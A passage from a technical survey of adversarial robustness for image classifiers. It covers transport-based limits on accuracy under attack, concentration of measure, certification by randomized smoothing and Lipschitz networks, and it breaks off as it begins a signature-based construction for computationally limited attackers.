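One half of the proof needs only an adversary that uses a pairing. For any pairing, let q be the probability that its two points lie more than 2r apart. Given a sample from either class, the adversary draws a partner from the other class according to the pairing. If the partner is within 2r, the adversary moves the sample to their midpoint, which is at most r away. Otherwise it leaves the sample unchanged.

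A share 1 − q of all pairs now ends at a common point. Whatever label the classifier gives to that point is right for one member of the pair and wrong for the other, so its accuracy on these pairs is 1/2. On the remaining pairs its accuracy is at most 1. Overall,

accuracy ≤ ½·(1 − q) + q = ½ + ½·q,

and the pairing with the smallest q gives the tightest limit.

This adversary's strategy does not depend on the classifier, so the same strategy limits every classifier's advantage. The adversary must know the sample's class and both distributions, and drawing a suitable partner may require unlimited computation. Against an adversary that cannot draw such a partner, a classifier may keep an advantage greater than ½·D_r.

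The other half of the proof requires a classifier that attains the limit. Pydi and Jog construct one using Strassen's theorem, by which D_r equals the largest value of P1(A) − P0(A′) over all closed sets A, where A′ is the set of all points within 2r of A. (If no set attains the largest value, some come arbitrarily close.) The classifier outputs 1 at every point within r of A and 0 everywhere else. A move of length at most r cannot take a class 1 sample from A out of the region where the classifier outputs 1, or bring a class 0 sample from outside A′ into that region. The accuracy under attack is therefore at least ½·P1(A) + ½·(1 − P0(A′)), which equals ½ + ½·D_r.

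### Conditions

The formula with 2r requires the midpoint to be a possible input. If the only inputs are the points 0, 1 and 2, an adversary with a budget of 0.5 cannot change any input, so the best advantage stays at 0.15 even though the formula gives zero. Bhagoji and colleagues avoid this problem by checking whether the two points share a permitted perturbation, rather than whether they are within 2r of each other. Their version also covers budgets that no metric describes. It requires the inputs to form a complete separable metric space. The set of permitted perturbations of each input must also be closed and nonempty, and must not suddenly grow when the input changes slightly. Ordinary Euclidean space with a fixed budget satisfies these conditions.

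Both theorems score the classifier against the class of the original sample, as Döttling and colleagues do, and both assume that the classes are equally likely. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, by Pydi and Jog, extends the formula to classes that are not equally likely by allowing the two distributions to have different total mass. It also fixes a gap in some of the earlier theory. If a classifier's region for one label is an arbitrary set, the set of inputs from which an adversary can reach it may be too irregular to have a probability in the usual sense. This problem does not arise in Euclidean space if the region has a well-defined volume. Pydi and Jog also prove that in Euclidean space the game between adversary and classifier has an equilibrium, so the best attainable advantage is the same whichever of them moves first.

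The limit ½·D_r is exact only if the defender may use any classifier. For a restricted family, such as networks of a fixed architecture, it is still an upper bound, but the best classifier in the family may fall short of it.

### Two Gaussian classes

Suppose that both classes are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and that class 0 has mean −1 and class 1 has mean 1. Without an attack, the best classifier puts its threshold at 0 and is right with probability Φ(1) = 0.841, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An adversary with budget r lowers the accuracy most by adding r to every sample from class 0 and subtracting r from every sample from class 1. Each mean is then 1 − r from the threshold, so the accuracy drops to Φ(1 − r).

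Pairing points from the two classes confirms that no other classifier does better. At r = 0.5, the adversary can only merge points within 1 of each other, so the pairing shifts as much of the mass as possible by exactly 1. Pairing every x from class 0 with x + 2 would not help, because those points are 2 apart. Shifting class 0 by 1 gives a normal distribution with mean 0, which overlaps with class 1 in a share 2·Φ(−0.5) = 0.617 of its mass. The remaining 0.383 is D_r, and ½ + ½·0.383 = 0.691 matches the accuracy of the threshold.

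| Budget r | D_r | Best accuracy | Best advantage | Accuracy of the threshold at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.683 | 0.841 | 0.341 | 0.841 |
| 0.5 | 0.383 | 0.691 | 0.191 | 0.691 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.309 |

When r ≥ 1, no classifier does better than one that ignores its input. Thresholding does worse, because the adversary can push most samples across the threshold.

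D_r is often hard to compute, but a more familiar distance can bound it. If the best pairing has an average distance of W, the probability of a distance above 2r is at most W/(2r), so the best advantage is at most W/(4r). Pydi and Jog found that bounds of this kind are often too loose to use. In the Gaussian example, W is 2, so at r = 1 the bound is 0.5, the highest possible advantage, while the true limit is zero.

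With several features, the best classifier may depend on the adversary's budget. Bhagoji and colleagues solved the case of Gaussian classes with equal covariance for a wide range of metrics. Suppose that one feature has means of −1 and 1 in the two classes and a hundred others have means of −0.2 and 0.2, all independent with standard deviation 1. Without an attack, the best classifier weights each feature by its mean and has an accuracy of 0.987. An adversary that may change every feature by 0.2 can erase the difference between the classes in all hundred weak features, which lowers this classifier's accuracy to 0.640. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has an accuracy of 0.788 under this attack, the best possible, but only 0.841 without an attack.

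Accuracy and robustness conflict here because the adversary's metric does not match the shape of the data. If the adversary had a Euclidean budget, the same classifier would be best at every budget size until guessing became the best strategy. The conflict would also not arise under the stricter definition of Suggala and colleagues, which uses the classifier that is best without an attack as the reference.

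### Class means and linear classifiers

Fawzi and colleagues published an earlier limit for linear classifiers in 2015, measuring robustness by the average distance from a sample to the decision boundary. The limit depends on what they call distinguishability, which for linear classifiers is the distance between the means of the two classes.

The argument is short. For each sample, let s be its distance from the boundary, counted as positive on the correct side and negative on the wrong side. The average of s is at most half the distance between the class means, because the boundary is flat and s changes at the same rate everywhere. The unsigned distance equals s for correctly classified samples and −s for the others. It therefore exceeds the average of s by twice the distance that the misclassified samples lie beyond the boundary, averaged over all samples. If the error rate is e and no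 sample lies further than L from the boundary, then

average distance to the boundary ≤ ½·(distance between class means) + 2·e·L.

A linear classifier for two classes with nearly equal means is thus either inaccurate or easy to fool. Other classifiers can avoid this limit. For example, if the two classes are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 3, a classifier that assigns every input beyond ±1.57 to the wider class has an accuracy of 0.742. For a budget of 0.5, the best boundaries are at ±2.24, according to the formula that Pydi and Jog derive for this case. The accuracy under attack is then 0.640, which is an advantage of 0.14 even though the class means are equal.

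### Limits computed from image data

For a finite set of images, one can compute D_r exactly. Two images from different classes conflict if the adversary can turn both into the same picture, which for Euclidean distance means they are at most 2r apart. Any classifier gets at least one of the two wrong under attack, so the computation looks for the largest number of conflicting pairs that share no image. If each class has 2,000 images and the largest number of such pairs is 500, every classifier gets at least 500 of the 4,000 images wrong under attack, an error rate of 12.5%. By a classical theorem on matchings, some classifier gets only 500 wrong.

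Bhagoji and colleagues computed the lowest error any classifier could achieve under attack for 2,000 training images from each of two classes in three collections: MNIST (handwritten digits, here 3s and 7s), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They compared this minimum with the error of networks trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. Without an attack, these networks were 99.9% accurate on the first two collections and 97% on CIFAR-10. Under attack, they made more errors than the theoretical minimum, and the gap widened as the budget grew. Training no longer converged beyond Euclidean budgets of 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 had the lowest limit even though its two classes were the best separated, since it took a much larger budget to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing. The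 networks' errors were measured with only one attack, so the true gap may be wider.

With more than two classes, conflicts can involve several images at once. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) assigns each image the probability that a randomised classifier labels it correctly despite the attack. If the adversary can turn several images of different classes into the same picture, their probabilities can add up to at most 1, because the classifier's label probabilities for that picture add up to at most 1. The best classifier maximises the average of these probabilities under all such constraints. Finding that maximum is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

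Randomising can help when there are three classes. If three equally frequent images belong to different classes, and each pair shares a possible perturbation but no perturbation is common to all three, a classifier can identify each image's class with probability 1/2 by choosing at random between the two candidates. Its advantage over guessing is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. A classifier that doesn't randomise can guarantee the correct class for only one of the three images, so it has no advantage. If all three images share a perturbation, randomising no longer helps, and the best advantage is zero. With two classes, some deterministic classifier always achieves the best advantage.

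The full linear program is too large to solve for ten classes, so Dai and colleagues computed lower and upper bounds on the loss (the error rate under attack). They got the lower bound by keeping only the conflicts among two, three or four images, and the upper bound from a method for finding large sets of images without any conflict. The two bounds were nearly equal at small budgets. For CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean budget of 3, there were about 3 million conflicts among three images and 10 million among four, but adding them to the conflicts between pairs didn't change the lower bound.

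They compare these limits with the best models on a public leaderboard for provable robustness. The first four columns below give their figures. With ten classes, the advantage is the accuracy minus 1/10.

| Images | Euclidean budget | Loss of best provably robust model | Lowest possible loss | Advantage of the model | Best possible advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
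| MNIST | 2.0 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

A provable loss counts every image without a proof as an error, so these models may do better against actual attacks. Adversarially trained networks also showed a large gap between their loss and the lowest possible loss. On three classes of CIFAR-10 (planes, birds and ships), such a network could not get its loss much below 0.6 at a budget where the lowest possible loss was close to 0. Random guessing would give a loss of 0.67. Larger networks helped a little at small budgets and not at all at larger ones. Dai and colleagues attribute the gap either to the kinds of functions the networks can represent or to failures in training, but they could not tell which from their experiments. They found a much larger gap than earlier work had found with two classes.

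Other researchers have extended the theory to continuous data. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives further bounds from optimal transport, including some that use the geometry of high-dimensional data. Dai and colleagues say that Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023) have a more general theory for several classes, but that in practice it yields approximate numbers.

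### A sample and its source

The minimum loss computed from training images applies only to those images. The best classifier for a sample can fit chance features of that sample, for instance by giving each input the label of the nearest training image. On average, its loss on the sample is no higher than the loss of the best classifier on the whole distribution. A clearly positive minimum is evidence that no classifier can avoid some loss on the whole distribution, but a minimum of zero may only reflect how sparsely the sample covers the space.

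Pydi and Jog likewise consider it unreasonable to expect a perfectly robust classifier for the true distribution under very strong perturbations, even though they found a lower bound of zero for classes 3 and 5 of CIFAR-10 when the adversary could change every pixel value by 40/255. They tried to fill the space between images by surrounding each one with Gaussian noise. When the noise had a standard deviation of half the average distance between images of the two classes, the lower bound at a Euclidean budget of 3 rose from 0 to 0.25.

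This figure depends heavily on the noise, which is strong enough that the best classifier would confuse two images at the average distance 16% of the time before any attack. Because the minimum for the original images is zero at a budget of 3, images of different classes are more than 6 apart. The noise in each pixel therefore has a standard deviation above 3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. No photograph remains recognisable under such noise, so the 0.25 is a valid limit for the noisy distribution but gives little information about real photographs.

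### Concentration of measure

A second family of limits comes from the errors a classifier already makes. In some high-dimensional distributions, almost every point lies close to any set that is not extremely small, a property called concentration of measure. Unless the set of misclassified inputs is extremely small, a small perturbation can therefore move most inputs into it.

Diochnos and colleagues calculated the best advantage any classifier can keep under their error-region condition when inputs are strings of n random bits and the budget is the number of bits the adversary may flip. For large n, an adversary can raise any classifier's error rate from 0.01 to 0.50 with fewer than 1.17·√n flips, and to 0.99 with fewer than 2.34·√n. Direct calculations for three values of n agree closely with these limits.

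| Bits | Flips to reach an error of 0.50 | Share of all bits | Flips to reach an error of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37 | 3.7% | 74 |
| 10,000 | 117 | 1.2% | 234 |
| 100,000 | 370 | 0.37% | 740 |

The square root comes from the number of ones in a random string, which has mean n/2 and standard deviation ½·√n. Suppose the classifier errs exactly on the 1% of strings with the fewest ones. These have at least 2.33 standard deviations, or about 1.17·√n, fewer ones than average. Half of all strings have at most n/2 ones, so flipping about 1.17·√n ones to zeros moves any of them into the error region. An isoperimetric inequality (a theorem about which sets have the smallest boundary for their size) shows that no other error region of the same size is harder to reach.

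The theorem requires a positive ordinary error rate, since a classifier that matches the true labels everywhere has no error region. The transport limit instead concerns the best classifier and can be positive even if that classifier never errs without an attack. Bhagoji and colleagues add that concentration bounds become informative only above a critical budget that depends on the space.

Similar theorems exist for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, but Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that none of the proved limits cover the distributions that produce images or voices. The property can fail completely for clustered data. Suppose 99% of inputs are strings with at most a tenth of their bits set to one, and 1% are strings with at least nine tenths. A classifier that errs only on the second group also has an error rate of 0.01, but the adversary must flip at least 80% of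 the bits to move any input from the first group to the second.

Natural images fall somewhere between uniform bits and isolated clusters, but the minima computed from training sets cannot show where. If 60,000 black-and-white pictures of 784 pixels (the size of MNIST) consisted of random bits, two of them would typically differ in about 392 pixels, and even the closest two would very probably differ in around 300. With a budget of 33 flips, no two pictures would conflict, so the computed minimum would be zero whatever their labels. Yet 33 flips are enough to raise an error rate from 1% to 50% on this distribution. A minimum of zero on real digits therefore cannot show whether their distribution has strong concentration or none.

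Diochnos and colleagues mention one way these theorems might apply to real data. If natural images were the output of a smooth function applied to Gaussian or uniform random numbers, an adversary could exploit concentration in those numbers, and smoothness would keep the resulting change to the image small. This argument assumes that such a function describes natural images well enough, which the theorems do not prove.

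### Ceilings and individual classifiers

Both kinds of theorem give upper bounds on performance. If D_r is small, no classifier can have a large advantage against an unlimited adversary. If D_r is large, a robust classifier exists, but the proof doesn't provide an efficient way to learn it from examples, and a given network may still fail on every attacked input. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2.0, the upper bound on advantage for the training images is 0.90, while the best provable advantage in the comparison by Dai and colleagues is 0.10. The upper bound is the same for every network, so finding a lower bound for a particular network requires analyzing how it responds to perturbations of particular inputs.

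## Certificates for single inputs

A certificate is a proof, for one input, that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the classifier's output. If the classifier labels a test image correctly and the image has a certificate of Euclidean radius 1.0, no attacker limited to perturbations smaller than 1.0 can cause a misclassification of that image, however much computing power the attacker has.

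The best-known way to certify large networks is randomized smoothing, which replaces a classifier's single answer with a vote over its answers on noisy copies of the input. Lecuyer and colleagues (2019) proposed it as a provable defence, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that can be certified from the vote alone.

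### Smoothing as a distinguishing problem

Smoothing turns any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. Given an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to assign to x plus Gaussian noise. The noise is independent in every pixel, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Suppose an attacker moves x to x′, a distance r away. In a distinguishing game, a player receives a noisy copy of one of these points and guesses whether it came from x or x′. The base classifier can play by outputting 1 when it assigns the copy to class A and 0 otherwise. Its distinguishing advantage then equals the change in class A's share of the vote. The total variation distance between the two noisy distributions therefore limits how much any base classifier's vote can change.

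The noise hides which of two inputs it was applied to, as encryption does in the cryptographic game. A certificate requires the base classifier's advantage at telling x from x′ to be small.

The total variation distance is easy to calculate. The noise is the same in every direction, so only the position along the line through x and x′ carries information. On this line there are two normal distributions with standard deviation σ and means r apart. The best test cuts halfway between the means, which gives a distance of

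2·Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1,

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function.

If σ = 0.5 and the base classifier assigns 90% of the noisy copies of x to class A and 10% to class B, class A keeps its majority as long as its share falls by less than 0.4. This is guaranteed when 2·Φ(r) − 1 < 0.4, or Φ(r) < 0.7, which holds for r below 0.52. The certificate is valid, but a closer analysis of the same vote gives a larger radius.

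### The Neyman–Pearson radius

The total variation distance is the largest advantage any distinguisher can reach, and the distinguisher that reaches it may be inconsistent with the vote we observed. At r = 0.52, the test that reaches an advantage of 0.4 outputs 1 with probability 0.7 on copies of x and 0.3 on copies of x′. Our base classifier has a vote share of 0.9 on copies of x, so it cannot be this test.

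Cohen and colleagues therefore look for the worst base classifier among those that give class A a share of at least 0.9 at x. This classifier is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to the perturbation, by an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma. It assigns points up to some distance from x in the direction of x′ to class A, and points beyond that to class B. For a share of 0.9, the boundary must lie 1.28 standard deviations from x, since Φ(1.28) = 0.9, which is a distance of 0.64 when σ = 0.5. If the attacker moves x by 0.64, the centre of the noise is on the boundary and the vote is tied. For any shorter move, class A keeps its majority even under this worst classifier.

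If class A has share p at x, its share at x′ is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This lower bound stays above 1/2 as long as r is below σ·Φ⁻¹(p). At r = 0.52 it is 0.59, compared with 0.50 from the total variation argument.

The difference between the two radii grows as the vote becomes more decisive. These are the values for σ = 0.5 and two classes:

| Share of class A | Radius from total variation | Neyman–Pearson radius |
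|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.66 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 0.67 | 1.55 |

Even a unanimous vote could not raise the first radius above 0.67, because at that distance some distinguisher already has an advantage of 0.5. The second radius has no such limit. A test that almost never errs on copies of x must also accept most copies of a nearby x′, and a single number for the best overall advantage does not capture this constraint.

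With more than two classes, what matters is the lead over the runner-up. If class A has share p and no other class has a share above q, the radius is

R = ½·σ·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is again 0.64. If the remaining 10% is split evenly between two classes, q is 0.05 and the radius rises to 0.73.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that, if p + q is at most 1, R is the largest radius that can be certified from these shares alone. For every perturbation longer than R, some base classifier has the same shares at x but a different winning class at x′. A real network may well resist larger perturbations, but proving it requires more information about the network than these shares.

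### The link to differential privacy

Smoothing came out of work on differential privacy, a standard for algorithms that publish results computed from personal records. The standard requires that an algorithm's output distribution barely change when one person's record changes. In a common form, with parameters ε and δ, the probability of any set of outputs can rise to at most e^ε times its old value plus δ. The same inequality limits how far a vote can shift if we replace "databases that differ in one record" with "images within distance r of each other".

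According to Cohen and colleagues, Lecuyer and colleagues used inequalities from this literature to prove a Euclidean guarantee for Gaussian noise and a Manhattan-distance guarantee for Laplace noise, which has heavier tails. The Euclidean radii were valid but much smaller than R.

The running example shows how the privacy parameters relate to the two radii. The total variation bound is the privacy inequality with ε = 0 and δ equal to the total variation distance. At r = 0.64 that distance is 0.48, so class B's share could be as high as 0.10 + 0.48 = 0.58, and the certificate fails. The same pair of noisy distributions also satisfies the inequality with ε = 0.82 and δ = 0.27. Since e^0.82 is about 2.27, class B's share is then at most 2.27 × 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.50, which matches the Neyman–Pearson limit.

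Each valid pair of ε and δ gives a linear bound on the share after the attack, and the best pair depends on the starting share. A trade-off function combines these bounds. For each false-alarm rate on copies of x, it gives the lowest rate at which a test can miss copies of x′. If we count every vote against class A as an alarm, the false-alarm rate is 1 − p, and the lowest possible miss rate is the smallest share that class A can have at x′.

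Lyu and colleagues (2024) use trade-off functions in adaptive randomized smoothing, where the classifier processes the input in several noisy steps and each step may depend on the results of earlier ones. With Gaussian noise, two steps with noise levels σ₁ and σ₂ reveal as much about the input as one step with noise level σ, where 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂². For example, two steps at 0.71 have the same effect on the certificate as one at 0.5. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies differential privacy to a network that removes noise from the input in 20 successive steps.

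In *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*, Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019) call a randomized classifier robust if its output distributions at x and at every allowed x′ are close in Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ. If this must hold at practically every input, the condition is identical to Rényi differential privacy, so researchers can transfer methods between the two fields. However, the condition only limits how much the output distribution can change, and a classifier that ignores its input satisfies it perfectly. Certifying a prediction also requires checking that the leading class is ahead by more than the permitted shift can erase.

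### Sampling, voting and abstaining

For a neural network, nobody can calculate the vote shares exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from samples. Their certification algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the base classifier on a small number of noisy copies of x (100 in their experiments) and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run it on a much larger number of fresh noisy copies (100,000) and count the votes for the candidate.
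3. Compute a lower bound on the candidate's true share that is wrong with probability at most α (0.001).
4. If the bound exceeds 1/2, output the candidate and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The first two steps use separate samples because choosing the winning class and estimating its share from the same votes would bias the estimate upwards. The algorithm also treats all remaining votes as if they went to one other class, which may understate the radius but never overstates it.

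Suppose the candidate class receives 90,000 of 100,000 votes at σ = 0.5. The lower bound on its probability is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63, close to the ideal 0.64. With 900 of 1,000 votes, the bound falls to about 0.866 and the radius to 0.55.

Large radii need many more samples. Even if all n votes agree, the bound is only the n-th root of α, so the number of copies puts a ceiling on the radius. For σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001:

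| Noisy copies | Bound if all votes agree | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

On 2019 graphics cards, certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, took 110 seconds. Predicting a label without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the algorithm abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

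### What the certificate proves

For one input x, a fixed base classifier and a fixed noise level, the theorem behind the algorithm guarantees the following with probability at least 1 − α over the random samples. The algorithm either abstains or returns a label and a radius R such that g gives this label to every point less than R away from x. The attacker may know everything about the base classifier and the noise level but must not be able to predict the samples, because the statistical bound in step 3 requires them to be independent of x.

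The proof covers the smoothed classifier g. The base classifier may still change its answer after a tiny perturbation, and so may a prediction based on a small number of votes. An attacker who stays within the radius can push the vote close to a tie, and the prediction algorithm will then often abstain. Cohen and colleagues note this and suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the lead stays large. Under strong robustness, such an abstention counts against the classifier even though the certificate was valid.

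A certificate does not guarantee that the label is correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a model that is confidently wrong at x remains confidently wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, which real computers do not provide.

For other inputs, a certificate at x guarantees only the label the classifier assigns to those inside its radius. In *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) call robustness at one input local and robustness over a population of inputs global. To describe performance over a population, researchers certify a test set and report certified accuracy at radius r, the share of inputs that are labeled correctly and have a certified radius of at least r. Subtracting 1/k, for k equally likely classes, gives a guaranteed advantage on the test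 set, which only estimates the advantage on new inputs.

An attacker may already have altered the input that a deployed system receives. If the attacker moved the input by less than the radius certified at the altered input x′, the original lies inside the certified ball, and g gives both the same label. But x′ may lie closer to a decision boundary than the original did. In the two-class formula, a move of length b can reduce the exact radius by as much as b, so the original needs a radius of at least 2b to guarantee that the altered input has a radius of at least b.

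### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet photographs with 100,000 noisy copies each and a failure probability of 0.001. The certified accuracy was 49% at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. They tuned the noise level separately for each radius, because more noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. At the setting that was best for a radius of 3.0, accuracy without any attack was only 44%. (Their table gives a noise level of 0.5 for the result at radius 2.0. By their own formula, 100,000 copies cannot certify more than 1.91 at that level, so the entry probably belongs to a noise level of 1.0.)

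A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel value by the full 255 levels, 100 values by about 25 levels each, or 1,000 values by about 8. Spread over all 150,528 values of a standard ImageNet picture, the same radius allows a change of only two thirds of a level each. A Euclidean certificate therefore gives some protection under the maximum norm, but very little for large images. Even so, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that earlier work achieved state-of-the-art certified robustness under the maximum norm by converting certificates from Gaussian smoothing in this way.

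Most progress since 2019 has come from base classifiers that handle noisy images better. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves an ImageNet picture by a distance of about 194, some 300 times the radius in the running example. A classifier trained only on clean pictures is not prepared for images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues added noise to the training images. Later researchers placed a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The proof still holds because the theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the two networks can be treated as one. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) combined an existing diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise step by step, with a classifier that was 88.6% accurate on clean images. Denoising in one step is fast but leaves errors. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that on CIFAR-10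 the denoised images were further from the originals when the noise was greater, and trained the classifier on especially bad cases.

*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) trains a single network, rRCM, instead of using a separate denoiser. It first trains the network to represent clean and noisy versions of an image similarly, then fine-tunes it on labels. The paper compares rRCM with earlier methods on 500 ImageNet photographs at 99.9% confidence and reruns the diffusion-based methods with 10,000 copies instead of 100,000.

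| Method | Noisy copies | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with Gaussian noise (2019) | 100,000 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 1 min 20 s |
| Diffusion denoised smoothing (rerun) | 10,000 | 61.0% | 41.4% | 21.2% | 3 min 52 s |
| DensePure, five votes per copy (rerun) | 10,000 | 64.6% | 38.4% | 18.4% | 52 min 20 s |
| rRCM, deepest version | 100,000 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 1 min 41 s |

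The 51.2% at a radius of 1.0 is the highest figure in that comparison. It corresponds to a guaranteed advantage of about 0.51 on the test images, compared with 0.37 in 2019. With 500 images, chance alone can move such a percentage by about 4 points in either direction, so the 0.6-point difference between DensePure and rRCM at radius 0.5 could be due to chance. rRCM's lead at the larger radii is too large for chance alone to explain, although the reruns with fewer copies were at some disadvantage.

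The best noise level depends on the radius, so one smoothed classifier cannot match a whole row of this table. The proof compares copies of x and x′ that carry the same noise, so it does not hold if the noise level differs between the two points. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that the level can still be chosen separately for each input as long as it is constant throughout the certified region, and reports strong results at both small and large radii.

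Other work tries to reduce the number of samples. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual number at 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per input. The method replaces these runs with a formula that treats part of the network as linear near x, and then samples from a simple distribution fitted to the result. The paper reports almost ten times less computation per certificate and higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing. However, its confidence bound covers the sampling from the fitted distribution and does not by itself cover the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. The paper offers a separate theoretical justification for this approximation. Its accuracies are not directly comparable with those in the table.

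### Certificates without sampling

Deterministic methods derive a radius from the network's structure, so their certificates have no probability of failure. Some of these methods, called complete, decide whether any perturbation within a given radius changes the output. For networks built from standard ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero), this problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no complete method had scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 units.

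Bound propagation gives up completeness for speed. It calculates a range of possible values for every unit in the first layer, uses them to calculate the ranges for the next layer, and continues to the output. The ranges always contain the true values but may be too wide.

A network with a single input x illustrates the problem. One unit computes x + 1, another computes x + 0.5, and the output is the first minus the second. The classifier chooses class A if the output is positive. Near x = 0 the output is 0.5, so no small perturbation can change the class. For a budget of 0.2, the first unit ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and the second from 0.3 to 0.7. Subtracting these ranges gives an output between 0.1 and 0.9, so the method certifies class A. For a budget of 0.3, the computed output range is −0.1 to 1.1 and certification fails, although the actual output is still 0.5. It fails because the method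 treats the two units as if they could vary independently. In a deep network, such errors accumulate from layer to layer.

Another approach limits how strongly the whole network can amplify a change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance r never moves the output by more than L·r. When the list of class scores moves by at most L·r in Euclidean distance, the difference between any two scores changes by at most √2·L·r. As Brau and colleagues explain, the prediction is therefore constant within a radius of

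(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2·L).

With L = 1 and scores of 1.0 and 0.3, the radius is 0.49. Calculating it takes a single run of the network.

The same principle applies to smoothing. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that Φ⁻¹ of any smoothed vote share has Lipschitz constant 1/σ. At σ = 0.5 this constant is 2, and dividing Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 by 2 gives the radius of 0.64 again. The noise level sets the constant for any base classifier, whereas a deterministic method has to control it through the design of the network.

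Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L for the whole network, but in an ordinary network this bound is far too large to be useful. Fifty layers with a constant of 1.5 each would give a bound of more than 600 million. Designers therefore build layers whose constant is at most 1, usually from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. They also train the network to separate its scores, because even with a known constant, the radii are tiny when the scores are close together.

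Standard attention, the central component of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified by Lipschitz bounds at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Smoothing doesn't have this restriction; rRCM, for example, is a transformer.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) replaced both attention and convolution with orthogonal matrices and simple shifts of image features, which made it possible to train Lipschitz networks with up to 2 billion parameters. All its certificates are for Euclidean distance and involve no sampling.

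| Images | Parameters | Accuracy without attack | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 0.14 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 0.28 | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 0.42 | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 41.0% | 1.0 | 22.4% |

The two ImageNet rows describe different models, each trained for its own radius, and the CIFAR-10 model also used synthetic training images. At a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, the new model has a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for the best earlier Lipschitz network in the paper's comparison. This is less than half of the 51.2% that rRCM achieved with smoothing, though on a different number of test images.

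Hu and colleagues argue that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses, because up to 0.1% of its certificates may be false and lowering this rate takes many more samples. At that rate, a system that certifies a million inputs could issue up to 1,000 false certificates. But lowering the rate takes fewer extra samples than they suggest. When all votes agree, reducing the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million requires only twice as many noisy copies for the same radius. Their objection to the computation smoothing needs in the first place is harder to answer, since it takes thousands of runs of the network to produce a certificate that a Lipschitz network provides in one.

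## Proofs that rely on a computationally limited attacker

A certificate rules out every adversarial perturbation within its radius, however much computing power an attacker has. Digital signatures offer a weaker guarantee. A valid signature exists for every message, and the scheme is secure only because nobody without the secret key can find it in a feasible amount of time. A classifier might be safe in the same way if adversarial examples lie close to almost every input but no efficient algorithm can find them. It would then have computational robustness but lack information-theoretic robustness, which holds against attackers with unlimited computing power.

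Garg and colleagues proved that this can happen. Their example is a classifier that checks a digital signature before it answers.

### A classifier that checks signatures

A one-time signature scheme consists of three efficient algorithms. Key generation produces a secret signing key and a public verification key. Signing uses the secret key to sign a message. Verification uses the public key to accept or reject a signature, and it accepts every honestly made one. An attacker who knows the public key and has seen the signature on one message of its choice must have only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a different message.

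Construction 7 in the paper starts from any classification task and any classifier h for it. An input of the new task comes about in four steps:

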